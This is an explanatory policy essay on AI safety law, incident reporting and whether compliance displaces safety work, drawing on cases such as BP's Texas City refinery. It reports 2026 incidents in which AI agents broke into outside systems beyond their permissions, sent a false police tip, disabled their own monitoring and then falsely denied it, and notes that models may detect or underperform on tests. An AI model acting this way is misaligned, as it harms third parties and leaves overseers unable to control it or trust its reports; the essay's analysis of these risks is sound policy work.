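When a model misbehaves, a company must decide how serious the event is and whether any law requires a report. OpenAI describes these as separate steps. Staff first assess a possible incident under an internal response plan, which deliberately uses broader definitions than the law does. They investigate and contain the incident, and analyse whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting. In principle, an event can therefore lead to repairs even if the company never reports it to a regulator.

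Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much can fall outside the legal criteria. The details of the Medicare case come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Those of the Philadelphia case come from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and Anthropic's own report.

| Incident | Event | Company found out | Others found out |
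|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July, over about two and a half days | Days later, from Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | By September | Australia's government learned in September |
| Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | July | Within about two months | Police learned after about two months; Anthropic published its report on 9 October |

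Nobody appears to have died or been injured in any of the three cases, and none came close to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The law's remaining category covers deceptive models, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception and is hard to apply to a false tip that the police website marked as spam. On the published facts, the 15-day deadline probably didn't apply to any of the cases.

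*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also written a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and he regards the narrower approach as a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

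Europe's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might have covered OpenAI's two break-ins, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until August. Lawyers also still disagree about whether European law applies to incidents during testing.

Even a strict deadline might not have helped the victims much. The states' time limits start only when a company learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring could take two months to notice a breach and still report it on time. The ordinary report under SB 53 also goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, so Australia's government and the Philadelphia police wouldn't have received it. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct effects as minor.

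The companies therefore disclosed incidents that SB 53 probably didn't require them to report, though more slowly than the law requires for the incidents it covers. Candour may have been one reason, but they also faced other legal pressures. In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Anthropic published its report 17 days before it filed its prospectus, when leaving out a known problem could have exposed it to claims from investors. These pressures don't prove why either company published, but any of them could have mattered more than SB 53's deadline.

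OpenAI has also acknowledged different numbers of incidents publicly and to investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The gap suggests that an investigation can bring out information that neither voluntary disclosure nor the reporting rules had made public. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid 60 serious incidents, because the two figures may rest on different definitions.

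If a developer's key risk indicator counted only legally reportable incidents, it might have stayed at zero through a summer in which agents repeatedly escaped control, while an indicator that counted every loss of control would have risen. The attorneys general list earlier warning signs at OpenAI, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and staff who sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several simultaneous evaluations. None of these would have been reportable under SB 53 on its own, but a safety team would have wanted all of them in the risk register.

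A later case comes closer to the legal definition. Boone notes that in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied it. This happened during ordinary internal use rather than a test, and it involved both deception and an attempt to get around controls.

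It would still be reportable only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI makes that judgement first. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents trying too hard to finish their work, but also said it had no satisfying explanation. If OpenAI accepted the benign explanation, it could reasonably decide that the law didn't require a report. It would have a much stronger reason to file one if it thought the agents might be hiding their aims. Because these reports are confidential, the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

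## Does compliance work displace safety work?

A safety law can prompt a company to do work it would otherwise have skipped, but it might also weaken the company's existing efforts. Economists and psychologists call the second effect crowding out. For example, someone who acted out of concern for other people may do less once the main reason to act is to avoid a fine. Compliance can also draw attention and money away from existing safety work.

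A new law could weaken a company's safety work in four ways:

- the penalty changes people's motives, so they avoid a danger only as far as the fine makes it worthwhile;
- legal tasks take up time and staff that would otherwise go to finding and fixing hazards;
- lawyers take over decisions that engineers or safety researchers used to make;
- managers treat a completed procedure as proof that the danger is under control.

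Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a company could hire enough lawyers that its researchers lose no time to compliance work, and still let the lawyers decide too much. Nearly all the evidence comes from places such as day-care centres, refineries and factories, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

### Fines and motives

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent was late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine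 without explaining why.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and found the same pattern. Lateness rose most among families who were often late before the fine.

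One explanation is that the fine changed the parents' motives. A late parent had been imposing on a teacher's kindness, and now seemed to be buying extra child care at a low price. A related experiment by the same researchers gives this some support. People answered 50 IQ test questions, and those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

But the researchers also describe an explanation that doesn't involve a change in motives. The centres' contract didn't mention any consequence for lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. When the fine was introduced, they may have concluded that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The experiment couldn't show which explanation was right, and only the one about motives involves crowding out.

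Later evidence is mixed. In 2020 online surveys describing a similar situation, people said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when the hypothetical fine was removed. A French city that began fining late parents also had fewer delays after a year. The city had explained to parents how lateness affected the staff, set higher fines for longer delays and for parents with higher incomes, and could exclude children as a last resort.

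The fined parents are a poor model for an AI company. Companies already make many decisions by comparing costs, so a fine may have less guilt to replace. A company's fine also falls on its shareholders, not on the researcher who decides whether to run another test. And the parents knew they would be charged and face no further consequences, whereas a developer that violates SB 53 might go unnoticed or might face an investigation, lawsuits and months of bad publicity.

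The explanation about information applies more easily to companies. Managers might infer from a maximum fine of $1 million that California doesn't consider a broken safety promise very serious, much as the 10-shekel fine reassured parents. Managers who knew about the company's other legal exposure would have less reason to think so.

Individual employees' motives could more plausibly change. A researcher who used to report weaknesses because they were dangerous might feel less responsible for them once a compliance team took over. No published study appears to have examined whether this happens at AI companies.

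### Procedures that stand in for results

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without much detail on what employers had to do. Many employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they signal respect for the law whether or not they change who gets hired or promoted.

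Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and several colleagues studied about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over the period. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that employers in this way helped decide what the law required of them.

Symbolic compliance can be sincere. A personnel manager may believe in a grievance procedure that employees are too frightened to use. Edelman also accepted that symbolic structures can have real effects. An equal opportunity office, for instance, employs people who may push for changes that the company never planned.

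SB 53 gives developers similar freedom over the substance of their frameworks. If courts and regulators later judge frameworks by industry norms, the first few companies to publish one will have strongly influenced the standard. This is a prediction, since courts have had little chance to interpret the law.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). A hospital, for example, has to manage the risk that a surgeon will injure a patient, and also the secondary risk that people will blame the hospital and damage its reputation. Power argued that organisations were putting more and more effort into managing secondary risks. Professionals who fear blame keep records showing that they followed the correct process, and become reluctant to offer a judgement that might be wrong.

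An AI developer could have the same problem when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a model scores just below the company's threshold, but a tester still suspects that it is dangerous. Writing down the suspicion would help managers decide, but it could also embarrass the company in court. Recording only the score would be safer for the tester, and the file would still look complete.

Neither Edelman nor Power measured how often such habits lead to serious accidents. Power's book is an argument rather than a statistical study, and Edelman's evidence is about discrimination. An oil refinery explosion gives more direct evidence about physical danger.

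### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

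The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the causes of the explosion. BP also appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel, as it is usually known, and its staff interviewed more than 700 people (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

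Federal rules required BP to audit process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) at each refinery at least once every three years, and most audits lasted one working week. The Baker Panel found that the auditors mainly checked whether a refinery had the management systems the law required. BP didn't appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems were working well enough, or how the refinery compared with the best in the industry.

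Some refineries also recorded problems as fixed when they weren't. In 2002, auditors at Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported that the refinery needed to test its fire-water systems in two units, and the refinery marked the finding as closed. In 2005, auditors found that the systems still hadn't been tested, and wrote that the refinery had closed the earlier finding "with intent of compliance" rather than actual compliance. The CSB found a similar "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off on safety requirements that they had not met.

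BP also judged process safety largely by injury rates, which mostly reflect slips, falls and other everyday accidents. Its refining division's safety report for 2005 tracked eight measures, of which four covered deaths, injuries or vehicle accidents and four covered environmental performance. The Baker Panel concluded that good injury figures had given BP false confidence about the risk of a major accident.

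The law contributed to this mistake. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, required companies to record injuries but not the warning signs of an explosion, so the panel wasn't surprised that BP and other companies relied on injury rates. According to the CSB, OSHA also relied on them, concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and paying less attention to rare disasters. CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight* reported that OSHA had carried out only one process safety inspection at Texas City, despite several fatal accidents there over 30 years.

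Better indicators were available. Hazardous material escaped from equipment at Texas City 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would start monitoring such leaks, along with overdue inspections. Their later reports to the committee didn't cover the company's performance on either.

Texas City is therefore good evidence that managers can mistake procedures and convenient statistics for safety. It is weaker evidence that obeying the law displaced safety work, because BP was bad at obeying the law too. In 2003 a consultant told the company that it didn't treat knowledge of its legal duties on health, safety and the environment as a critical business need. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history.

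Stricter enforcement might have removed part of the hazard. In 1992, OSHA cited Amoco, which then owned the refinery, over a vent system similar to the one that failed in 2005. The agency withdrew the citation in a settlement, and Amoco didn't connect the vent to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed a flare for the system that later failed, but the company chose a cheaper option.

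Cost-cutting also explains the refinery's poor condition better than compliance work does. Maintenance spending there fell by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, and BP then challenged its refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 per cent.

A legal requirement could make safety spending easier to defend. BP sorted its refineries' requests for capital into money needed to stay legal and keep operating, money to maintain the plant over the long term, and money for new business. Managers rarely challenged the legal requests and examined the commercial ones most closely. Safety had no separate category, so an engineer would have had an easier case for a repair that a rule required than for one that addressed a hazard no rule covered.

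After the explosion, BP planned to raise spending on maintenance, inspections and training at the five refineries from $1.2 billion in 2005 to an average of $1.7 billion a year between 2007 and 2010. A $21 million fine can't explain an increase that large. The deaths, lawsuits and public investigations probably mattered far more, so the fine alone is a poor basis for predicting how a company will respond to danger.

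### Time and staff

Managers at BP's refineries also complained of "initiative overload", and workers at all five sites told the panel that paperwork kept them from concentrating on safety and operations. At the refinery in Carson, California, many managers said their departments didn't have enough people to keep up with the audits, paperwork and new programmes.

But most of this load came from BP's own head office. Its programmes included a driving standard, preparations for selling parts of the business, environmental compliance and process safety. Refineries received no extra money for new programmes and little advice about which to do first. Legal work can overload people in the same way, though nothing in the BP case suggests it is worse than other work.

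The effect of a new law on safety work depends on where the time for compliance comes from and how useful the required tasks are. Suppose an AI developer has 200 safety staff, and the law takes up a tenth of their time, equivalent to 20 full-time jobs. If half of that time goes into tests that reveal hazards, the company loses safety work equivalent to 10 full-time jobs. If it also hires 15 more testers to keep the promises in its framework, it gains the equivalent of 5 overall. In general, the change is *a − d(1 − u)*, where *a* is the safety staff added because of the law, *d* is the staff time diverted to legal tasks and *u* is the share of that time that improves safety anyway.

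The company could hire lawyers to do the paperwork instead. That would give the researchers back most of their time, but it might move decisions away from the people who understand the hazard.

The value of *u* probably differs between the duties in the new laws. Assessing a model for dangerous capabilities and securing its weights are safety work, while redacting a report for publication is not, though publishing it may help outsiders catch mistakes. Because the three state laws are similar, one set of documents should satisfy many of their requirements.

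Compliance and safety work may compete most for staff time during an incident. The engineers who have to stop a runaway agent are also the people who know what happened, and the company may have as little as a day to report it. A company can reduce this conflict by training other staff to collect the facts.

### Lawyers as owners

Research on computer break-ins suggests how lawyers can hinder learning from an accident. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to break-ins, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. Lawyers often controlled the investigation so that attorney-client privilege would keep its findings out of court. Some told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences, or limited which employees could read the conclusions.

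These lawyers were doing their job of protecting the client from lawsuits. But a security engineer who can't read the conclusions may not know what to fix. An AI developer investigating an agent's escape from a test faces a similar choice. Outsiders don't know how much of what developers learned from the 2026 incidents stayed with their lawyers.

Companies would fear lawsuits even without SB 53, though its new duty to report incidents may bring lawyers in earlier. The duty also limits how much lawyers can conceal, because a company can keep their advice private but still has to tell the state about an incident that meets the legal definition.

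At BP, lawyers don't seem to have displaced safety staff. The company had no senior leader dedicated to process safety in refining. Its specialists were spread across several departments and appeared to have little influence on major decisions. Three executives who were also responsible for production and budgets made many of the most important decisions. The Baker Panel recommended giving one high-ranking person the job of advocating for process safety.

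AI companies may have had the same gap. Malcolm Murray wrote in AI Frontiers in April 2025 that it was not standard practice to assign an owner to each area of AI risk. Financial institutions, by contrast, make one person responsible for following each type of risk, and those people meet regularly as a committee. If a hazard at an AI company had no owner, a law could hardly have caused it to lose one. The law might even encourage the company to appoint an owner, especially in Illinois, with its yearly audits.

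At OpenAI, lawyers oversee the compliance framework but not the safety framework, which is left to researchers. Compliance work would still displace the researchers' work if executives paid attention only to the framework that regulators read, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is happening.

### Inspections that reduced injuries

If legal pressure usually displaced safety work, inspections should do little for safety or even make it worse. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is not a reliable way to check this, because inspectors often visit after a recent accident or a complaint. Standard comparisons can give highly inaccurate results, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

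California's workplace safety agency avoided the problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries than the others and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs, which cover medical care and lost wages for injured employees. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or wages, or put firms out of business. On these results, enforcement improved safety overall, even if some employers also spent time on useless paperwork.

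The study tests the effect of inspections rather than laws, because both groups of workplaces had to follow the same rules. A factory inspector can see an unguarded machine, but an official reading a company's summary of its own tests has to rely on what the company wrote. The results therefore support inspecting AI developers more than they support collecting documents from them.

The study also measured injuries, the figures that misled BP. An inspection might prevent falls without making an explosion less likely. Disasters that kill more than 50 people are so rare that a change in their frequency would be hard to detect even in a much larger experiment. The 9 per cent reduction is good evidence against a general claim that compliance displaces safety, but little can be inferred from it about catastrophic risk.

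### Laws that require a company to write its own plan

SB 53 and similar state laws are what Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call management-based regulation. Such laws require each company to study its own hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, rather than requiring particular equipment or limiting the harm a company may cause. *Management-Based Regulation* discusses examples from food processing, chemical safety and pollution, including OSHA's process safety rule, which applied to BP's refineries.

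Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which companies differ greatly and regulators can't easily measure the harm. Frontier AI fits, since developers know far more than officials about what their models can do, and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. But companies may write a plan and ignore it, or look only for improvements that save them money. Governments therefore still have to check whether the plans are good and whether companies carry them out.

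In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the environmental economist Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen American states that required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution. Using data on about 31,000 factories nationwide, Bennear found that those covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other factories did, and were more likely to report taking steps to prevent pollution at its source. Massachusetts, for example, didn't require factories to carry out their plans, so planning itself may have led managers to notice things worth fixing.

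This evidence is limited because factories reported their own releases and the benefit seems to have faded after about six years. Pollution is also an easier problem for a company to care about. A factory that wastes less of a chemical spends less on it, while a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a valuable product.

BP's Texas City refinery was also subject to a management-based law. BP's refineries wrote hazard analyses and carried out the required audits, but equipment inspections were sometimes years overdue, and OSHA rarely checked. The results at BP and at the factories Bennear studied may have differed because the kind of harm was different. The factories had to count their toxic releases every year, so managers could see whether a plan was working. At BP, the figure managers watched most closely would have changed little before the explosion.

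### When regulation adds to safety work

These cases suggest when a law is more likely to add to safety work than to replace it.

| A law is more likely to add to safety work when | Evidence | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody checks the hazard as well as the documents | California's inspections reduced injuries; BP's audits missed serious weaknesses | Partly: the EU can evaluate models itself, but California relies mostly on documents |
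| The figures that managers watch track the serious harm | BP relied on injury rates; factories counted toxic releases | Partly: developers test for dangerous capabilities, but few incidents count as reportable |
| The required tasks reveal hazards, or extra staff do them | Pollution plans helped; unfunded programmes overloaded BP's staff | Unknown |
| Experts on the hazard keep control of the response | Lawyers restricted the findings about computer break-ins | Mixed at OpenAI, unknown at most companies |
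| The consequences are serious and people know the reason for the rule | A small fine failed in Haifa; a broader scheme worked in France | Small state fines; larger penalties in the EU |
| The company was doing little beforehand | An inference from the other cases | Varies greatly |

A law can displace only safety work that a company was already doing or would have done. Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks low scores, which suggests that many developers had little formal risk management to displace, although some may do more in private. SB 53 would probably add the most at a company that had released models without publishing test results. A developer with a strong voluntary programme could lose more safety work if its staff started aiming for the legal minimum.

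Of the four dangers, the best supported for frontier developers is that following procedures will replace getting results. Managers who saw only that documents were on time and that there were no reportable incidents would be in much the same position as BP's executives, who had good injury figures while the number of leaks was rising.

AI developers have one advantage over BP. Their safety frameworks already require tests of whether a model can help to build weapons or break into computers. These tests measure the risk of disaster more directly than a count of minor injuries does. SB 53's disclosure rules reinforce this advantage. It would shrink if models learned to perform below their ability during tests, or if companies chose tests that were easy to pass.

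There is much less evidence that fines will weaken developers' motives. The Haifa result concerns parents who were fined less than $3, and it has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve motives. Lawyers' control over investigations is a more serious worry, but the evidence for it comes from another field and concerns lawsuits more than safety laws.

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether compliance is taking time from safety research. No frontier developer appears to have published figures for 2025 and 2026 that would let outsiders compare its safety staff or budget before and after SB 53 took effect. A useful comparison would need to show how many people test models and build safeguards, how many hours they spend on legal documents, and how many compliance staff the company hired. It would also need a consistent definition of safety work, since one company might count the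 staff who filter abusive messages while another counted only researchers.

Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because companies cut safety work for other reasons. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. So a fall in safety staff after January 2026 would not be enough to show that the law caused it.

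## What the passing of a law says about danger

A new law may be evidence about a danger as well as a source of fines. If legislators looked into frontier AI and decided it needed rules, a developer might wonder whether its own estimate of the danger was too low. How much the developer should revise that estimate depends on what the legislators knew and why they voted as they did.

### Pooling what legislators know

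In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) argue that people can learn from a law even if no legislator knows more than they do. Their example is a ban on smoking in public. Each legislator might have picked up a hint about whether other people's smoke is harmful, perhaps from a doctor or a constituent. Any one hint could be wrong, but a majority vote combines many of them. People who see the ban pass may conclude that smoke is more dangerous than they thought, and smoke less around others even if nobody enforces the ban. Dharmapala and McAdams call this a theory of informative law.

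The theory relies on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 legislators vote on whether a hazard is severe, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. The result needs four conditions:

- the vote is between two options, one of which is correct;
- each legislator is more likely to be right than wrong;
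- one legislator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely;
- legislators vote for what they believe.

Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), because voters who share misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake. If all 101 legislators relied on one briefing, the majority would be about as reliable as the briefing.

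For the same reason, a lopsided vote isn't necessarily stronger evidence than a close one. Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) describes an argument that, beyond some point, extra votes to convict add almost no evidence of guilt, because near-unanimity suggests that jurors followed one another, while a few dissenters suggest that they didn't.

*Is there an "informative" function of law?* (Tena-Sánchez and León, 2018) tested whether people learn from laws in this way. The researchers told 505 people that studies disagreed about whether LED lights damage the eyes. Four-fifths of them also read that a group of participants, acting as a legislature, had voted on whether to ban the lights. Everyone then rated how much the lights increase the chance of cataracts, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (cataracts are certain). The average rating was 1.98 among people told the ban had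 passed, 1.74 among those told it hadn't, and 1.73 among those told nothing about a vote.

The ban had a small effect, which was statistically significant only when the researchers combined groups. It made almost no difference whether the legislators had seen a report that settled the question (1.98) or had voted without it (1.97). People seem to have reacted to the ban without considering how much the legislators knew, a mistake risk managers should avoid.

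A law can reveal things other than danger. *Expressive Law and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Geisinger and Stein, 2016) gives the example of a law requiring car seats for children. Parents might infer that driving without one is risky, or that their neighbours disapprove of it. If the legislature later raised the penalty, they might infer that many parents were breaking the rule.

For an AI developer, public disapproval matters mainly to compliance risk, because it makes stricter laws more likely. News of violations could even make safety worse. When day-care centers in Haifa began fining parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, notes that one possible explanation is that the fine showed parents that many others were already late. Similarly, SB 53's penalties for ignoring a safety framework might lead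 a developer to infer that its rivals had been ignoring theirs.

### How far to move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *S* mean that the hazard is severe and *L* that the law passes:

*P(S given L) = P(L given S) × P(S) ÷ P(L)*

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a hazard is severe. It also thinks the law would have a 60 per cent chance of passing if the hazard were severe and a 30 per cent chance if it weren't. In 1,000 such cases, the hazard would be severe in 100, and the law would pass in 60 of those. It would also pass in 270 of the other 900. The hazard would therefore be severe in 60 of the 330 cases where the law passed, so the company should raise its estimate from 10 to about 18 per cent if the law passes.

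| Chance the law passes if the hazard is severe | Chance it passes if the hazard isn't severe | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If the legislature was equally likely to pass the law either way, the company has learned nothing about the danger and should keep its estimate at 10 per cent.

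A rise from 10 to 18 per cent nearly doubles the expected harm, but it might not change the score on a risk matrix with wide bands.

### Other reasons a law might pass

Legislators can support an AI law for many reasons that have little to do with the size of the danger, such as lobbying. Rasmusen points out that the chicken industry would like the government to warn people about cholesterol and the beef industry would not. If people think such warnings reflect only interest-group politics, they will learn nothing from them.

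Legislators may not want to know the facts. *Clueless Politicians* (Cotton and Li, 2016) describes a model in which a politician sometimes prefers to stay ignorant about a reform, even when information is free, because interest groups then compete harder and contribute more money. The result is theoretical, but if it holds in practice, it would undermine Condorcet's assumption that voters, in this case legislators, know something useful.

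Commercial and public-spirited groups can also want the same law. Economists call them "bootleggers and Baptists", because both benefit when the government bans Sunday alcohol sales. *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, by Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, argues that such tacit alliances help explain why some regulations last. Anthropic could be in both groups, since it warns about catastrophic risk and might gain from rules that bind its competitors.

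Lobbying against a bill can have the opposite effect. If industry opposition reduced the chances of passing from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.1, the law's passing would be stronger evidence of danger, and the estimate would rise to 31 per cent. OpenAI opposed SB 53 while Anthropic supported it, so it is hard to say whether lobbying strengthened or weakened the evidence.

Public fear can get a law passed whether or not it is justified. Kuran and Sunstein studied "availability cascades", in which people come to believe in a danger because they keep hearing about it and then press the government to act. The law professor Amitai Aviram told the University of Illinois News Bureau that good politicians have a knack for choosing issues on which people most overestimate the risk. Voters credit the law when the feared disaster doesn't happen.

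Accidents are better evidence of danger than fear is, but a developer may already have taken them into account. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited the summer's escaped AI agents when she argued for an international agreement. OpenAI already knew about its own agents. If it raised its estimate of the danger after the escapes, and again after a law they prompted, it would count the same evidence twice.

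Copying between states creates a similar problem. If a company treated the laws in California, New York and Illinois as three independent judgements, each twice as likely to pass if the hazard were severe, its estimate of the chance of a severe hazard would rise from 10 to 47 per cent. If New York and Illinois would have copied California regardless of the danger, the estimate should rise only to 18 per cent. The right figure is probably in between, since Illinois added a yearly audit, which suggests that its legislators exercised some independent judgement.

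### When the developer knows more

Developers often know more about the hazard than legislators do, and legislators get some of their knowledge from developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments need the power to block dangerous models, and notes that the company's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. If Congress passed a law because of that finding, Anthropic would learn that Congress had believed it, but would learn nothing new about the model.

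Knowing more doesn't guarantee a better estimate, though. BP had figures showing that leaks at Texas City were increasing, but its executives still trusted the injury rates. A developer with a valuable model to release has a reason to interpret doubtful test results favourably, while a legislator who knows less may also have less at stake. Some people inside a company can also learn of a danger from a law, such as a director who has never read the safety team's reports.

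For a developer that tests its models carefully, the vote on any of the current state laws probably justifies only a small increase in its estimate of the danger, well below the jump from 10 to 18 per cent. A company that has done little testing should give the law more weight, because its own estimate rests on less evidence.

### The California expert report

The evidence that legislators gather can be more useful than their votes for judging danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed a broader AI safety bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, took no position on any particular bill, but its principle of "trust but verify" shaped SB 53, according to Anthropic (2025).

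The report found growing evidence that AI models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or escape control, much of it from the developers' own publications. OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for hacking. Both companies already knew these findings, so they could learn little about their own models from seeing them in the report.

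A developer could learn more from the findings about testing. Bommasani and colleagues cited new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so tests may underestimate the harm the models could do in use. A company that based a low risk estimate on such tests had a reason to trust that estimate less, whatever the legislature did next. Bommasani and colleagues also described oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important evidence about their products, but were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI developers.

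The report also distinguishes harms with clear evidence, such as scams, from those with growing but uncertain evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53 mostly concerns the second group. The report quotes an international panel's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. A legislator who accepted that argument could vote for SB 53 while thinking a catastrophe unlikely, especially since the law mainly requires disclosure. A vote to ban frontier models would be stronger evidence of alarm, because a ban would require a much greater sacrifice.

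### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a standing scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office. Members can't have conflicts of interest with AI providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must describe the facts and the reasons behind it. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take action. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

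A developer could learn much more from such an alert than from a new law, because the alert would concern a specific model and might include facts the panel had gathered itself. But the panel can also issue an alert because a model meets the AI Act's general test for systemic risk, for instance by exceeding the computing threshold. The developer already knows how much computing power it used, so it would learn little about the danger from that kind of alert.

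The panel may also be more credible because it can't ban anything. Hanson (1998) argues that people discount a regulator's warnings when they suspect it has an interest in exaggerating or is under an industry's influence, and that they may take warnings more seriously from a regulator without the power to ban. The comparison is imperfect, since the Commission can act on the panel's alerts.

Article 90 doesn't require anyone to give the developer the panel's reasons, so a company might first hear of an alert through a request for documents. The panel has also had little time to issue alerts. It held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

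### Pooled incident reports

Incident reports from several companies could reveal a pattern that no company can see alone. If five developers each found one agent that had switched off its monitoring, each might dismiss the case as a fluke, but someone who saw all five reports would suspect a common weakness. Bommasani and colleagues give this as a benefit of incident reporting, and suggest that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers.

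They also warn that companies may not report everything. In other fields, compliance with even mandatory reporting can be low, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Reporting works better when people share an interest in solving the problem, or when the system protects those who report. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents. Because of underreporting, a year with no reported AI incidents would be only weak evidence that the models were safe.

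Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, so that reports are consistent and important cases don't get lost among trivial ones. But SB 53's narrow definition probably excluded the summer's three best-known incidents, which other developers could have learned from. California's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may therefore contain less about early warnings than the companies' voluntary disclosures do.

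Of these sources, pooled reports are the most likely to give a careful developer new information, provided that they include near misses and reach other companies in enough detail. An alert about a specific model could be just as valuable to that model's developer, but there may be very few such alerts.

### What competitors have to do

A law can change a developer's safety risk by changing what its competitors do, even if it provides no new information about the developer's models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete.

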